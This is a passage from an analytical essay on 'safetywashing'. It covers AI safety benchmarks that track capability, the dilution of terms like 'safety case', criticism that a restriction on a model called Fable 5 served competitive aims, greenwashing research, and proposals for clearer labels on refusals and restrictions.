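Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. The link with capability again depended on how the score was calculated. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the score covered both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it covered only the safe ones.

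A benchmark can also measure something other than capability and still reveal little about danger to the public. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how bad each failure is. It adds that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model does. A developer can therefore report a true score that gives people the wrong idea of how safe they are.

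### Safety terms in national security

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organizations have borrowed terms from safety engineering and weakened their meaning, which could get people killed. They call this "safety revisionism".

A good example is the "safety case", the engineering term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The level of acceptable risk is set outside that argument. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. In a democracy, elected representatives and regulators have a say in such limits.

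AI developers have used "safety case" for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as a catastrophe or how unlikely it must be. A defense official who knows the term's older meaning could assume that a system with a safety case meets military standards and approve it, putting soldiers and civilians at risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to using competition with China to justify faster AI adoption with lower safety standards. In the lead argument for Fable 5, a similar concern was the reason for a restriction. A national lead can therefore be used to justify either more precautions or fewer.

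The comparison of definitions is convincing. The claim that the new terms will mislead officials is plausible, but it is a prediction. Returning to the engineers' vocabulary would also have a drawback, because Khlaaf and Myers West do not count general worries about the misuse of a model as safety hazards in the traditional sense. A filter on dangerous biology might then no longer be called a safety measure, even though it protects people from disease.

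US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future will not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". His remark resembles what Stevenson called a "quasi-definition", which Macagno and Walton explain as changing the attitude attached to a word without changing its meaning. Vance also called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering, so he wanted at least some of what engineers mean by safety, even though he used the word with mild contempt.

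### Evidence that the label is losing trust

The best-known warning about Fable 5 came from Dean Ball, whom Goldman quotes as saying that the hidden limit "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the cynical view that AI companies exaggerate danger as an excuse for monopoly. Ball's White House experience makes this worth taking seriously, because he is partly judging how people in government will react. But this is one person's judgment, written within about a day of the model's release.

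Others reacted as Ball expected. *open platforms beat power plays*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses Anthropic of using "safety" arguments to hinder potential competitors, and puts the word in quotation marks. It adds that the sudden rule changes made developers wonder about relying on any single provider of closed models. This is also testimony, and the article's title suggests an existing preference for open platforms.

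Opponents of AI laws have used the same suspicion. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for a rush of state legislation. Niels Provos later argued that Anthropic's proposed federal law would turn safety into a barrier against competitors. Sacks made his accusation eight months before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the limit cannot have created the suspicion, though it gave critics a better example.

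It is hard to find a law that failed because of this, and one of the main proposals in Congress is called the SAFE AI Act. The statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" relied on readers believing that a company should be safe, so its signers still considered "safe" a term of approval.

A survey could settle more of this by asking the same people, before and after June 2026, how much they believe companies' safety claims. No such survey seems to exist. General polls about AI are a poor substitute because people may distrust AI companies for many reasons unrelated to how the companies use the word "safety".

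Research on greenwashing offers better evidence, though from a different market. *The spillover effect of greenwashing behaviours* (2019) reports three studies with 377 participants in total. When one brand greenwashed, people became less willing to buy green products from other brands in the same industry. This is close to the damage Ball feared, because honest companies lost trust over something they had not done.

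Bocconi University's *greenwashing experience changes perspectives* describes fashion industry research that starts from a similar idea, that consumers question sustainability claims more as companies make more of them. If buyers of AI models react the same way, a developer that calls every restriction a safeguard could weaken its competitors' safety claims as well as its own. But many of these buyers are companies that can run their own tests, so they may depend less on labels than shoppers do. Members of the public may depend on labels more than shoppers do, because they cannot test a filter on biological weapons.

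### When the accusation is wrong

People have always resented some safety restrictions. Many drivers disliked seat-belt laws, and biologists disliked Fable 5's first biology filter. That people dislike a restriction is therefore weak evidence that the restriction has a hidden purpose, even if a company profits from it.

The word was also broad long before AI companies used it. Nancy Leveson's definition of a loss covers anything that stakeholders value, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that traditional safety engineering can protect military assets. Words can change meaning without anyone trying to mislead. ICAR points out that the newer meaning of "culture", which seemed like a trick in 1938, is now one of several in the dictionary.

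"Safety" is a broad word, which weakens the complaint that companies have corrupted a once precise term. But listeners still can't tell from the word what is being protected. A customer who reads that a model has new safeguards does not know whether they protect the public or the developer's revenue.

People can also use the charge of safetywashing to dismiss real protections. For example, when Sam Altman mocked Anthropic for withholding Mythos Preview, a listener could have concluded that the company had invented the danger, although independent testers found that it was real.

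Desai and colleagues share this concern and acknowledge that people could use their findings to argue against safety evaluations. They want to improve the evaluations, and a poor benchmark for bias is a reason to build a better one.

An accusation that a restriction protects a developer's lead, like the label "safety", is informative only if people use it selectively. If critics accuse 90% of competitive restrictions and 10% of protective ones, an accusation is good evidence that a restriction is competitive. If they accuse 90% of both, it is no evidence either way. Critics are therefore more credible when they also say which restrictions they accept, as Lambert did.

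### Better labels

The simplest remedy is for developers to admit their competitive reasons, as Anthropic did when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025. In the example with 200 restrictions, if companies stopped calling 80 of the 90 mislabeled ones safety measures, the label would again be right 90% of the time, and no filter would have to change.

Each developer has an incentive to wait for others to admit their competitive motives first. A developer that calls a competitive restriction "safety" keeps all the approval it gains, while the loss of trust may spread across the industry, as it did in the greenwashing experiments. Admitting a competitive motive could also give a rival's lawyers a statement to use against the developer.

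Developers could instead use separate labels, such as "public safety", "competitive use" and "national security". Anthropic's refusal categories are already similar, and the company used the phrase "competitive use safeguards" in its system card. Adding the label to each refusal message would take very little work, and a blocked user would know what sort of complaint to make. But a block on distillation may protect both the public and the developer's revenue, so it would need two labels. A developer could also list "public safety" first on every refusal.

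A fuller remedy is for the developer to publish, for each restriction, who could get hurt without it and how, what evidence the developer has, and what it stands to gain. An honest explanation of the limit on AI research might be that Fable 5 could help a careless developer build a dangerous model, that Anthropic has not measured how much the limit delays such developers, and that the limit also enforces Anthropic's ban on competing models. Readers could then judge how strong the safety reason is.

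Researchers have tried something similar with their own papers. One of them, commenting on Scholl's post, described a questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce existential risk from AI. Another commenter predicted that it would make safetywashing worse, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to fill it in. A defender of the questionnaire replied that vague claims were already common, and that a written answer at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

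The defender has the better argument when outsiders can check part of the answers. Ren and colleagues asked researchers to report how closely each new safety benchmark tracks capability, a figure that anyone with the models can recalculate. A developer could also report how many harmless requests a filter blocks and let an evaluator confirm the number.

A government could help by issuing guidance like the US FTC's Green Guides, which advise companies to avoid broad environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" and name the specific benefit, such as how much recycled material a package contains. The guides are not binding, but the FTC can sue a company whose claims deceive consumers. A similar guide for AI could advise developers to replace "safeguard" with a description of what the measure blocks, much as ISO and IEC advise for the adjective "safety". Developers would also have less reason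 to wait for one another, because the same advice would apply to all of them at once.
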